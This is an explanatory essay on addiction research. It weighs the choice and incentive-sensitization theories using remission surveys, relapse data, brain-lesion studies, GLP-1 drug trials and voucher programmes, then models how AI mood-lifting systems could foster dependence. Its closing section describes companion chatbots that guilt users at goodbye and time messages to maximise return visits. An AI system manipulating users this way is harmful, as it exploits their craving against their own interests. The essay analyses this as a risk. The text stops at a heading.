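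The time people take to give up a drug does not match the pleasure it gives. Robinson and Berridge list nicotine among the drugs that are not strongly pleasurable, yet people took longest to give it up. Nicotine users are also the most likely to become dependent at some time in their lives, at 67.5 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent of alcohol users, 20.9 per cent of cocaine users and 8.9 per cent of cannabis users, according to estimates from the same survey quoted by Drug Policy Facts. This fits a theory in which "wanting" outgrows "liking". But tobacco is also legal, widely sold and easy to combine with a job, and most of its harm comes late, so smokers have less immediate reason to stop.

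If an intervention is supposed to be reversible, these delays matter more than the share of people who eventually recover. A drinker who becomes dependent at 20 and recovers at 36 has spent most of early adulthood addicted.

### Does quitting get harder with time?

Heyman found that a simple formula fits the data closely:

$$R(Y) = A\,(1 - e^{-rY})$$

Here $R(Y)$ is the share in remission $Y$ years after dependence began, $A$ is the share who will eventually reach remission, and $r$ sets how quickly they reach it. For cocaine, $A$ is 0.98 and $r$ is 0.17. With this value of $r$, about 16 per cent of those still dependent recover each year. Of 100 dependent people who will all eventually recover, about 84 are still dependent after one year, 71 after two and 51 after four.

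In this model, someone who has been dependent for ten years is as likely to quit in the next year as someone who has been dependent for one. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, concludes that the brain changes drugs cause do not make quitting less likely once a person is dependent. If he is right, sensitization that builds over years of use should matter little for recovery.

The close fit does not quite justify this conclusion. When people differ in how readily they quit, the quickest leave first, and the yearly rate for those who remain should fall. Heyman's figures for cocaine show that people do differ, with $r$ at 0.21 for white Americans and 0.09 for Black Americans. In an equal mixture of two such groups, the average rate would fall only from 0.15 to about 0.12 over ten years. That change would be easy to miss, especially because few people remained dependent on cocaine long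 enough to measure the later rates well. If the rate in a mixed population really were constant, individuals would have to become more likely to quit over time, perhaps because they grew older or their drug use caused more problems. That could hide a growing effect of the drug that made quitting harder.

The formula fits cigarettes least well. The best-fitting curve implied that 138 per cent of smokers would eventually quit. When Heyman capped the figure at 100 per cent, more of the oldest smokers had quit than the curve predicted. He suggests that some were in hospital and could not smoke. Many of those who never quit may also have died before the survey.

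### What counts as remission

A looser definition of remission can raise the recovery rate that a survey reports. In an American survey from the early 1980s, 57 per cent of people who had ever had a drug disorder were in remission. Three later surveys, including NESARC, found rates of 76 to 83 per cent for drug dependence. The earlier survey required a year without any symptoms, whereas the later ones allowed up to two symptoms. Someone who went from three symptoms to two would be in remission only under the later definition. The earlier survey also included milder drug abuse, so the definition of remission may not explain the whole difference.

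Some researchers divide recovery into finer categories. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* (Dawson, Grant and colleagues, 2006) examined 4,422 people who had been dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. It distinguished those who were still dependent from those in partial or full remission, and had a separate category for people who had no symptoms but still drank at risky levels. People in this last group have recovered by the usual definition but may still drink enough to damage their health.

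People can also stop being dependent on a drug without becoming well. In a Canadian survey described in *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible?*, of the people who had once been dependent on cannabis, 72 per cent were in remission but only 43 per cent were in good mental health, compared with 74 per cent of people with no history of cannabis dependence. Cannabis may not be the cause of this difference, because the formerly dependent group also had more difficult childhoods and lower incomes.

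### Why clinics see more lasting addiction

On any given day, a clinic's patients are disproportionately people with long addictions. Their doctors therefore have good reason to describe addiction as a chronic, relapsing disease, and often do. Suppose that 100 people become addicted every year, of whom 80 recover after two years and 20 after twenty. Once the numbers have settled, 80 × 2 = 160 people with short addictions and 20 × 20 = 400 with long ones are addicted at any moment. The long cases make up 71 per cent of the total, although only 20 per cent of people who become addicted have one. A survey of everyone who was ever addicted would mostly include people who recovered quickly.

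This example assumes that everyone who is ill is equally likely to see a doctor, but people who seek help tend to have more severe problems, including other psychiatric disorders. In NESARC, only 16 per cent of people currently dependent on drugs were in treatment, even though its definition of treatment included self-help groups and religious counselling. Heyman reports that among Robins's veterans, nearly 70 per cent of the small group who had received treatment relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12 per cent of the others. Men who were struggling had more reason to seek treatment, so this difference does not mean that treatment made them worse.

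Repeated attempts also help explain how people can relapse often and still recover eventually. If each serious attempt to quit had a one-in-five chance of lasting, four out of five attempts would fail, but about 89 per cent of people would succeed at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A doctor who followed each patient through only one attempt would mostly see failure. The 89 per cent figure depends on attempts being independent, and real ones are not, because a person who has failed nine times may be less likely than average to succeed at the tenth, or may have learned something useful.

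Even among people who seek treatment, heroin use can fall a great deal over time. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports on Australian heroin users 18 to 20 years after they joined a treatment study. When they joined, 98.7 per cent had used heroin in the past month, compared with 24.4 per cent at the follow-up. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 11 years. Use should have kept falling if a constant share of the remaining users had quit each year and few had relapsed, so either quitting slowed or relapses offset it.

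### People the surveys cannot interview

Recovery looks more common than it is when only survivors are counted. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* describes a study by Hser and colleagues of 581 people whom California had committed to compulsory treatment between 1962 and 1964. Death rates were high, and many of the people studied continued to use opioids. After 33 years, 56 per cent of the survivors gave a urine sample free of opioids. A urine test detects only use in the previous few days, so some of these people may have used heroin the week before.

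Deaths can inflate remission rates. Suppose that 100 people enter treatment for heroin addiction, and three decades later 50 have died and 28 are free of heroin. The remission rate is 56 per cent among survivors but 28 per cent among everyone who entered treatment. A household survey would include only the survivors and could not correct for the deaths. This matters most for heroin, because overdoses are common, and Heyman's table includes no opioids.

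NESARC also left out people in jails and prisons, where drug use is common, and Heyman calculates how much this could matter. If researchers missed one addicted person for every four they counted, and none of the missing people had quit, the true remission rate would be 64 per cent instead of about 80 per cent. If half of the missing people had quit, it would be about 74 per cent. For the rate to be 20 per cent, researchers would have to have missed three people for every one they counted, all still addicted, which would mean almost 20 million more addicted Americans.

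Heyman is right that so many people could hardly have escaped notice, but his argument works only for people who are alive. In follow-up studies he deals with missing participants differently, by averaging the remission rate among those found with the rate among everyone who began the study. If researchers began with 200 people and found 140, of whom 70 were abstinent, the two rates would be 50 and 35 per cent, and Heyman would use 42.5 per cent. This is a reasonable compromise when some of the missing people have moved away, but the estimate is too high when most of them are dead.

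Faulty memory could make the estimate too high or too low. People who recovered long ago may forget that they once met the criteria, which would make recovery look rarer than it is. Others may misremember how quickly they stopped, or hide current use. Deception seems to be a fairly small problem when people have nothing to fear from answering honestly. In a 1996 follow-up of the Vietnam veterans, 6 per cent said they had used opiates in the past 90 days, while hair tests detected opiates in only 4.5 per cent.

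These problems make the exact percentages quite uncertain, but they are unlikely to overturn the finding that most people who become dependent on cocaine or cannabis recover, usually without treatment. Long follow-ups of treated heroin users are less encouraging, and the Vietnam study covers too unusual a group to offset them.

### Reasons for stopping

Heyman reviews interviews with people who had quit, many of them without treatment. They often said they wanted to be better parents, to make their own parents proud or to stop embarrassing their families. Others worried about money, their health, going to prison or trouble from illegal activities. People who are married, have more education or earn more tend to recover sooner. Many people recover from dependence on illegal drugs in their mid-twenties, an age when many begin careers and families.

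These reasons are plausible, but people who failed to quit may have had them too. A father who still uses heroin can want his children's respect as much as one who has stopped. People who have recovered may also settle afterwards on the explanation that makes the most sense of their lives. Marriage and steady work could result from recovery as well as cause it, because a person who is using less is easier to live with and to employ.

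The long Australian study gives only weak evidence that work plays a role. People who lived mainly on wages were slightly less likely to have used heroin in the past month, but the difference was not statistically significant. Major depression predicted recent use much more clearly, roughly doubling the odds. Depression can make people care less about their future and can also make relief more valuable, so this finding doesn't favour one theory of addiction over another.

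### Choice or compulsion?

Heyman argues that people who quit for reasons like these are making a choice, whereas nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease because their children are ashamed of them. In his view, ordinary decision-making can lead people to make their lives worse without any compulsion, so he isn't claiming that addiction is sensible. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has also argued against the view that addicted people cannot help using drugs.

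One of his examples is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first as it becomes more distant, and then more gradually. A common formula for the present value of a reward is:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the reward's full value, $D$ is the delay and $k$ is how impatient the person is. Suppose a dose of cocaine available tonight has a full value of 50, and a good weekend that the dose would ruin has a full value of 100 but begins in three days. With $k$ = 1 per day, the dose is worth 50 tonight and the weekend only 100 ÷ 4 = 25, so the person takes the drug. Ten days earlier, the dose would have been worth 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 and the weekend 100 ÷ 14 = 7.1, so the same person would have sincerely planned to refuse. Breaking that resolution therefore doesn't prove that the person was compelled to take the drug.

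Heyman also cites experiments by Serge Ahmed's group in which rats could choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 85 per cent switched to saccharin, however much cocaine they had taken before. This counts against the view that cocaine takes over every rat's motivation. It is compatible with the finding that rats work harder for cocaine as they become sensitized, because cocaine can become more appealing to a rat and still appeal less than sweetened water. The remaining 15 per cent may resemble the minority of people who become addicted.

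Incentives can also change what people do. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes work by Stephen Higgins in which cocaine users who received cash for abstaining, along with education about the drug, stayed off it longer than people in a twelve-step programme. Records from 1943 at the federal hospital for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, show a similar effect of legal pressure. Six months after discharge, 13 per cent of voluntary patients were abstinent, compared with 27 per cent of those on probation and 31 per cent of those on parole. But about seven in ten of those on parole were not abstinent, even though they probably had a lot to lose. The records therefore show that addicted people respond to consequences, but that even serious consequences often fail to stop them.

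Robinson and Berridge accept that people with addictions make choices. They contrast addiction with Aristotle's example of compulsion, in which a strong wind carries a man away and he contributes nothing to his own movement. An urge, in their view, "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They compare it to starvation. A starving person can refuse food for a while, especially under threat, but thinks and dreams about it and finds it almost irresistible when it appears. Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton have similarly argued that addiction lies between compulsion and choice.

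This can fit with a great deal of self-control. Suppose someone resists a drug cue 99 times out of 100, and each occasion is independent. If they meet one cue a day, their chance of getting through a year without giving in is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.5 per cent. If they meet only ten cues in the year, it is about 90 per cent. Meeting fewer cues could also be part of the reason soldiers did better after leaving Vietnam, though giving in once does not amount to becoming addicted again.

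The high remission rates are therefore evidence that addicted people can stop, though "wanting" may still make stopping harder. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who misuse drugs when young stop on their own in their thirties or forties, and suggest that many of them never became strongly sensitized. That suggestion, like the theory's restriction to vulnerable people, is hard to refute without measuring sensitization. Heyman notes that critics similarly dismissed the Vietnam results by saying the veterans had never really been addicted.

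The two sides make some different predictions. Discounting makes a drug more tempting as it gets closer in time, whether or not anything draws attention to it. Sensitized "wanting" should rise when a cue appears, even if the person expects little pleasure and the drug is no closer. Robinson and Berridge's account also predicts that reasons for stopping should matter less when the source of the urge goes away. The recoveries among Parkinson's patients who stopped their dopamine agonist are consistent with this, since their families, debts and regrets may well have stayed the same.

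## Why people relapse, and treatments that reduce craving

Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory partly to explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. If sensitized "wanting" causes these relapses, a treatment that weakens the urge should prevent some of them, even if the person's opinion of the drug stays the same.

### How many people relapse, and how soon

*Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* puts the relapse rate at 40 to 60 per cent. This often-repeated range comes from a 2000 review by Thomas McLellan and colleagues, who counted people who returned to active use of alcohol or drugs within a year of leaving treatment. The rate would be lower if relapse meant becoming dependent again, because 15 to 30 per cent of patients had returned to use without doing so. For example, if 50 per cent of patients return to use, and 20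 per cent of all patients use without becoming dependent, only 30 per cent have relapsed into dependence.

Most relapses happen early. In 1971 William Hunt and colleagues averaged the results of treatment programmes for heroin, alcohol and smoking, and found that about two-thirds of people had returned to use within roughly three months. After that, relapse slowed, and the pattern over time was nearly the same for all three drugs. Acute withdrawal from heroin usually ends within a couple of weeks, so it cannot explain the relapses in the second and third months.

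The risk of relapse keeps falling for years after people stop using. Dennis, Foss and Scott (2007) followed people treated for addiction in Chicago for eight years, defining abstinence as using no alcohol or illicit drugs. Among those who had been abstinent for less than a year at the seventh-year interview, 36 per cent stayed abstinent for the next year. So did 66 per cent of those abstinent for one to three years and 86 per cent of those abstinent for more than three, though about one in seven of this last group still relapsed.

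This pattern doesn't show that each person's urge fades. People who relapse easily do so early, which leaves more resilient people in the long-abstinent group. Those who last may also have moved away from drug cues or learned to avoid them. A sensitized response could therefore persist for years while relapse became rarer. Similarly, craving in rats grows during the first month without cocaine, when they have no opportunity to relapse.

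### Does craving predict relapse?

Robinson and Berridge cite a 2022 meta-analysis of 237 studies with 51,788 participants, of whom 21,216 had a confirmed substance use disorder. Each study measured people's exposure to drug cues, their physical reaction to cues or their craving, and then recorded later drug use. A one-unit rise in these measures went with about twice the odds of later use or relapse (odds ratio 2.05, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.94 to 2.15). Craving in response to a cue was the best predictor, with an odds ratio of 3.01, compared with 2.16 for craving measured without a cue.

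The link with relapse was weaker. The meta-analysis defined relapse as drug use by someone who had been abstinent, and the odds ratio for it was 1.72, compared with 2.56 for drug use in general. If half of a group would otherwise relapse, an odds ratio of 1.72 raises the share to about 63 per cent (1.72 ÷ 2.72). Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. A statistical correction for this lowered the overall odds ratio from 2.05 to 1.31, although the correction works poorly when studies differ as much as these did. The studies also used many different scales, so "one unit" has no fixed meaning.

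Craving could predict relapse without causing it. People with a more severe addiction probably crave more and relapse more, and someone who has already decided to drink tonight may feel the urge grow as the evening approaches. The evidence about cues is stronger because some of the studies randomly assigned people to see drug cues or neutral objects. Across the experiments on cue exposure, drug cues were associated with more drug use (odds ratio 2.28). Craving is harder to test this way because experimenters can only provoke it, and doing so may change other things too.

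Most of the pooled studies concerned smoking or alcohol, and only nine concerned opioids. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse* reviewed 45 studies of people in treatment for other drugs, mainly stimulants and opioids. It found only an indication that craving predicts relapse for some of these drugs. For opioids, how much people used at the start was an important predictor. The case for craving as a cause of relapse is therefore weakest for heroin, the drug people most often associate with addiction.

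### Smokers who lost the urge after a brain injury

A stroke or other brain injury occasionally removes the urge to smoke. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* credits Naqvi and colleagues with the first report linking this effect to the insula, an area of cortex that helps represent the state of the body.

Naqvi's team studied 69 people who had been smoking more than five cigarettes a day for over two years when their brains were injured. As NIH (2007) reported, 13 of the 19 with damage to the insula quit, compared with 19 of the 50 with damage elsewhere. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.10), and many people have good reason to stop smoking after a stroke. The two groups differed much more in how they had stopped. Of the 13 quitters with insula damage, 12 had quit within a day of the injury, had not smoked since, had found it easy and had felt no urge afterwards. Only four of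 the 19 other quitters met all of the researchers' four conditions.

In the NIH announcement, Nora Volkow, who directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said that smokers with insula damage were 136 times more likely than those with other brain injuries to have their addiction erased. That seriously exaggerates the difference. Addiction was erased in 12 of the 19 smokers with insula damage (63 per cent) and four of the 50 with other injuries (8 per cent), so the first group was about eight times as likely to lose it. The number 136 is an odds ratio from a model that compared only the people who had quit.

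The smokers also described quitting from memory, and someone who has not smoked for years may remember it as easier than it was. But the later research does not depend entirely on memory. In a study of 156 smokers hospitalized after a stroke, those with insula damage had higher odds of staying abstinent for three months, and milder withdrawal and craving. According to *The Insula*, some patients with insula damage start smoking again, but they tend to go longer without smoking than patients with other injuries.

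Losing the urge to smoke is not the same as losing "wanting" or "liking". Naqvi's patients reported no loss of pleasure in food, but the researchers did not test whether they would still enjoy a cigarette. The researchers suspected that an automatic tendency to smoke might survive the injury. If it did, some of these patients would probably light a cigarette without thinking when a friend offered one, but they said they had not smoked again. Either the damage also weakened the automatic tendency, or smoking depends more on a felt urge than the experiments with undetectable doses of cocaine and morphine suggest.

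Other researchers have failed to replicate the link with the insula or have found similar effects after damage elsewhere. In *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) tried to explain these conflicting results by combining two groups of people who had smoked daily until a brain injury, 129 in all. Of these, 69 kept smoking and 34 stopped at once, easily, and without craving or relapse. The rest quit in a more ordinary way. The injuries that ended the addiction were in many different places, and no single location was significantly associated with remission.

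Joutsa and colleagues then used brain scans of 1,000 other people to find the areas where activity normally rises or falls as activity at each damaged spot rises. Injuries that ended the addiction tended to be in spots positively connected to the insula and parts of the cingulate and prefrontal cortex, where activity rises with activity at the spot, and negatively connected to the medial prefrontal cortex, where it falls. This pattern was similar in both groups of smokers, and it resembled the pattern in 186 other patients whose injuries were associated with lower scores on a test of alcoholism risk.

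These results suggest that nicotine and alcohol addiction depend partly on the same circuit, but they do not show what the circuit does. The connections were positive in the dorsal striatum and negative in the ventral striatum. This fits the habit theory at least as well as incentive sensitization, since Everitt and Robbins link compulsive drug use to the dorsal striatum. Joutsa and colleagues also used average connections from other people's brains rather than the patients' own.

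In some cases, pleasure from drugs may disappear along with the addiction. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* lists the case of a person who had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and other drugs for more than ten years. A methadone overdose then damaged the person's globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain. Afterward, the person got no pleasure from drugs, and four urine tests over six months were negative. A loss of "liking" might explain this recovery even if "wanting" did not change.

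None of these patients had to want to stop before the injury. This evidence doesn't justify damaging the brain as a treatment, and researchers are looking for gentler ways to reach the same circuit. Joutsa and colleagues point out that a magnetic stimulation device already cleared in the United States to help people quit smoking produces its strongest field over one of the areas they identified, though smokers still have to decide to go to a clinic for it.

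### Weight-loss medicines and alcohol

The gut and brain produce GLP-1, a hormone that helps regulate appetite. Medicines that imitate it, such as semaglutide, treat diabetes and obesity. Some patients taking them noticed they had lost interest in drinking, which led researchers to test the medicines as treatments for alcohol use disorder.

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far. It enrolled 108 Danish patients with obesity who were seeking treatment for their drinking. Half received weekly injections of semaglutide for 26 weeks, and half received salt water. The semaglutide pen can click, so all the patients wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones during the injection to keep them from knowing which one they were getting. Everyone was also offered up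 to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy.

The researchers counted heavy drinking days, when a man drank at least 60 grams of alcohol or a woman at least 48. The share of such days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. Adjusted for how much people drank at the start, the difference was 13.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four fewer heavy drinking days in 30.

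This is a useful effect, but patients on placebo improved nearly two-thirds as much as those on semaglutide. Therapy, regular visits and the patients' own decision to seek help could all have contributed. Stomach and bowel side effects were more common with semaglutide, so some patients could probably guess which injection they were getting even though the trial was blinded, and this may have influenced how much they said they drank.

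Three other trials, which Singh and Das (2026) review in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, had mixed results:

| Medicine | Participants | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly exenatide for 26 weeks (Klausen's team, 2022) | 127 people seeking treatment | Brain response to alcohol cues, in those scanned | Heavy drinking days |
| Weekly low-dose semaglutide for about two months (Hendershot and colleagues, 2025) | 48 people not seeking treatment | Alcohol drunk in a laboratory test, drinks per drinking day, weekly craving | Number of drinking days, drinks per calendar day |
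| Daily semaglutide tablets for eight weeks (Schacht and colleagues, 2026) | Planned for 135 people | Heavy drinking days, everyday craving, harm from drinking | Craving triggered by cues in the laboratory, drinks per day |

Only 58 of the 127 people in the exenatide trial completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. An exploratory analysis found a benefit in people with obesity, so the 2026 Danish trial enrolled only people with obesity. Exploratory analyses can easily find differences that are due to chance, but the Danish trial makes this finding more believable. It does not show that the medicine works only in people with obesity, and Schacht's team found some benefits without requiring participants to have obesity.

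GLP-1 receptors occur in brain areas involved in reward, and stimulating them may weaken dopamine signals, so these medicines could plausibly reduce "wanting". But the two most direct tests are discouraging. Exenatide reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues but did not reduce heavy drinking overall. The tablets did not significantly reduce craving when people met alcohol cues in the laboratory, which was that trial's main outcome.

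Hendershot's participants drank on as many days while taking semaglutide as before, but had fewer drinks on those days. Singh and Das compare the effect to a brake on escalation. Intoxication strengthens "wanting", so the medicine might weaken the pull of the next drink after the first one. If it mainly weakened the pull of a bar or a bottle, people might be expected to drink on fewer days. A simpler possibility is that people felt full or sick sooner. Singh and Das suggest measuring nausea and comparing medicines like semaglutide with other treatments that cause similar weight loss. Ratings of how much people enjoyed each drink would also help, because a drop in "liking" could produce the same result.

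Hendershot's trial is most relevant to people who have not decided to change, because its participants were not seeking treatment. Klausen and colleagues note that such people usually have a milder disorder and less motivation to cut down. Semaglutide still reduced how much they drank at a time, so its effect does not seem to depend on having already decided to drink less. Patients who take GLP-1 medicines for diabetes or obesity are an even better group to study, because they had another reason to start. Swedish records link semaglutide to fewer hospital stays for alcohol use disorder, and American records link it to fewer new cases and recurrences. But patients who get and keep taking these medicines may differ from others in their health, income or access to care. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes* reports a secondary analysis of a placebo-controlled trial,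 which largely avoids this problem. After 12 weeks, people taking dulaglutide, a related medicine, were drinking about 29 per cent less than those on placebo.

No randomised trial has shown that the benefit lasts after people stop the medicine, or that the medicine produces lasting abstinence. If sensitization persists during treatment, the urge could return along with appetite once they stop. The 2026 Danish trial could not test whether the benefit lasts because, according to AJMC (2026), the researchers collected no data on drinking after the trial ended. *Glucagon-like peptide 1 receptor agonists in substance use disorders* lists a trial of tirzepatide that will include people without obesity, but it is due to run until the end of 2028.

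### Paying people to stay off a drug

Contingency management rewards patients for abstinence. Patients give urine samples several times a week and receive a voucher for each drug-free sample. In a common version, the vouchers grow in value with each consecutive drug-free sample and return to the starting value after a positive one, so a patient who has been abstinent for weeks has more to lose.

In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested vouchers with 40 adults who were dependent on cocaine. All received counselling, and half could also earn vouchers for retail goods. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest period without cocaine averaged about 12 weeks, twice as long as the comparison group's.

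Kenneth Silverman and colleagues (1996) came closer to testing people who had not asked for help with the drug in question. Their 37 patients were taking methadone for heroin addiction but kept using cocaine. One group earned vouchers for cocaine-free urine, while the other received vouchers regardless of their test results. In the first group, 47 per cent stayed off cocaine for at least seven weeks, while only one patient in the second group stayed off it for more than two. Both groups got extra money and attention, so these cannot explain the result, and the reward had to depend on abstinence to work.

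A voucher gives the patient something to want besides cocaine. It does not remove cocaine from the patient's neighbourhood, and there is no obvious reason why it would make a pipe or a dealer less attractive. Yet it often works, which shows that a modest reward can outweigh the desire for cocaine, even in people with a serious addiction. But it is not always enough, since about half of Silverman's patients did not last seven weeks. Robinson and Berridge's account and Heyman's can both explain this mixed result.

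Much of the benefit fades when the vouchers stop. In 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues pooled 23 randomised trials that had tested people for drugs after the rewards ended, typically about six months later. People who had received contingency management still had higher odds of a clean test, but only 1.22 times those of the comparison group. If 40 per cent of the comparison group tested clean, about 45 per cent of the contingency management group would too. The confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 1.44, so the lasting effect could be close to zero.

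If the vouchers had only competed with an urge that stayed as strong as ever, the benefit should have disappeared once the vouchers ended. A small lasting effect might mean that some people used the months without cocaine to find a job, repair a relationship or get away from cues. Those gains would keep competing with the drug afterward.

To earn a voucher, patients have to want it and keep coming to the clinic, but they do not have to want abstinence for its own sake. These requirements still exclude people who would not give a urine sample for any amount the clinic could afford.

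### Who takes part in these trials

Almost everyone in the trials of medicines and vouchers had volunteered. The 2026 Danish trial recruited through advertisements, and its researchers knew from experience that a single screening call can lead people to drink less before treatment begins. They tried to correct for this by measuring each person's drinking over the worst 30 days of the previous 40. This makes the starting figure more realistic, but the sample still leaves out people who would have refused the screening call.

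Drinkers described as "not seeking treatment" can still be fairly willing to try it. The 50 who kept diaries for Meredith and colleagues were described that way, yet they had joined a trial of ibudilast, a medicine meant to reduce heavy drinking. The trial enrolled 52 of the 190 people who came to the first screening visit. Someone who refuses treatment, or who does not think their drinking is a problem, would not appear in either study.

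These trials can therefore show that a treatment helps people act on a wish to change, sometimes even a weak one. They provide very little evidence about people who want to continue. This matters for self-entrenching interventions because the people most strongly drawn to continue may be the least likely to volunteer for a treatment that weakens the attraction. Patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome, for example, resist having their medicine reduced.

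Weekly injections can help because of when people decide to have them. A drinker who feels determined on Monday morning can have an injection that still works on Friday night, so they do not need the same determination in the bar. They must decide again the following Monday, but in a clinic, away from most of the cues. People may also keep taking a treatment for reasons unrelated to the addiction. In the 2026 Danish trial, six patients on semaglutide dropped out, compared with 14 on placebo, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. All the patients had obesity, so losing weight may have given some of them a reason to return for the next injection whether or not they still wanted to drink less.

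## What the addiction model predicts for mood changes delivered by AI

An AI system could change someone's mood through conversation or by controlling a brain stimulator. It could do this on request, continuously, or at the moments most likely to keep the person using it. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts a different result in each of these three cases, because the result depends on cues and the timing of doses as well as on how good the person feels.

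### What exists in late 2026

People already use chatbots to feel better, and chatbots are becoming warmer. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how strongly they behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10.

Conventional brain stimulators deliver a current set by a doctor, but some newer ones, called closed-loop stimulators, adjust the current in response to signals from the patient's brain. On 24 November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University unveiled DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop stimulator for depression that has resisted other treatments. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), the team says that treatment worked in all six patients and that five reached remission. The team had no control group and had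 not published a paper, and its leader founded the company that plans the next trials.

Socialmag's *Après 31 ans de dépression sans répit, un homme de 44 ans* describes a man who had been depressed for 31 years and had tried 20 treatments. Surgeons placed electrodes in three areas of his cortex, and a system automatically adjusted the current to the state of his brain. His mood scores improved by 59 per cent in four months, and the improvement lasted at least 30 months. A single case cannot show how much the adjustment contributed.

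Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, considers closed-loop systems more effective than conventional ones, but lists finding reliable brain signals to guide them as an unsolved problem. At UCLA, people with severe depression may soon be able to stimulate their own brains with an implant, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026). All these devices are for patients. A system that tracks a healthy person's mood all day and raises it whenever it drops is still hypothetical.

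### Three designs

Consider a woman with a stressful job who uses an AI system to lift her mood. It could work in three ways:

- **Lift on demand:** she opens an app or presses a button and feels better within a minute.
- **Steady lift:** a device keeps her mood slightly higher all day without her doing anything.
- **Adaptive companion:** she talks to a chatbot that tries different messages and repeats whatever brings her back.

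| Design | "Liking" | "Wanting" | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift on demand | High at first, then level or falling | Grows, and attaches to the app and to the situations in which she uses it | Hard while the app is within reach; the urge may return with the cues |
| Steady lift | May fade as the higher mood comes to feel normal | Little for the lift itself, but possibly more for other rewards | Little urge to resume, but her mood may drop, and staying takes no effort |
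| Adaptive companion | High enough to keep her from leaving | Grows if cues and pressure bring her back | Hardest, because the system reacts when she starts to leave |

A mood lift available on demand most resembles an addictive drug. Opening the app quickly lifts the user's mood, so its icon and the bad meetings after which she usually opens it could both become cues that make her want the lift. She would also use it in bursts, the pattern that made rats most eager for cocaine. This prediction assumes that the lift releases enough dopamine to sensitize her, but the chatbot trials did not measure whether it does.

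The steady lift gives her nothing to press and no sudden change to notice, so it lacks the breaks between doses and the cues that matter in Robinson and Berridge's theory. But Parkinson's patients who seldom crave their dopamine agonist can still develop an urge to gamble. A device that acted on dopamine might likewise make her want other things more. If she switched it off and her mood fell, she might switch it on again just to feel better.

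Switching off a stimulator might not restore a patient's earlier state. ScienceAlert's *Experimental Brain 'Pacemakers' May Rewire Circuits Linked to Depression* reports that deep brain stimulation remodelled white matter in mood-related brain regions of three monkeys. Researchers do not know whether it does the same in people. If it does, some of the benefit might last after the stimulation stops. Stopping would then be less painful, but the intervention would also be less reversible.

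A closed-loop stimulator adjusts its current to the patient's state, so it is not entirely steady. If the current rose whenever her mood fell, and she could feel the difference, she might learn to associate gloomy thoughts with relief. A chatbot that became noticeably warmer whenever she sounded sad could have the same effect. Someone designing a steady lift in mood would therefore need to check what the user notices as well as the average dose.

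Some features of the adaptive companion already exist. Several companion apps respond to a goodbye with guilt or a hint of something to come. An app could create a craving without anyone intending it to. If a message at nine in the evening brings the woman back more often than one at noon, a program that maximises her visits will send more messages at nine, and each one is a cue. The program could also keep her by becoming more enjoyable or more useful, which would give her good reasons to stay, but the number of visits doesn't show whether she returns for those reasons or because of a craving.

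### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration, and come from no experiment. Suppose a person keeps using a system as long as "liking" and "wanting" add up to at least 5, which is what they could get from doing something else. "Liking" starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 a week until it reaches 2. "Wanting" starts at 0. Each week it keeps 80 per cent of its level and gains 1:

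$$W_{t+1} = 0.8\,W_t + 1$$

| Week | "Liking" | "Wanting" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

"Wanting" keeps the person from ever leaving. Without it, they would leave in week 3, when "liking" falls to 4.5. Each week, use adds 1 to "wanting" and 20 per cent of it fades, so it levels off at 5 and the total approaches 7.

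Suppose this person loses access when "liking" is 2 and "wanting" is 5. If "liking" stays at 2 and "wanting" keeps fading by 20 per cent a week, "wanting" falls to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56. After three weeks the total is 4.56, and the person would no longer return if given access. If "wanting" fades by only 2 per cent a week during the break, reaching that point takes 26 weeks. Sensitization can last for months or years in rats, so the slower rate may be closer to what the theory implies for a drug.

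A small change in how fast "wanting" grows can determine whether the person ever leaves. With a weekly gain of 0.5 they leave in week 6, and with 0.7 in week 8, but with 0.75 they never leave. Two products that look similar in the first month could therefore have very different long-term effects.

A person can also stay without any "wanting". If a steady mood lift held "liking" at 6, they would never leave, and the benefit would fully explain why. This example assumes that "liking" and "wanting" can be measured in the same unit, which no current rating scale provides.

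### Rational addiction

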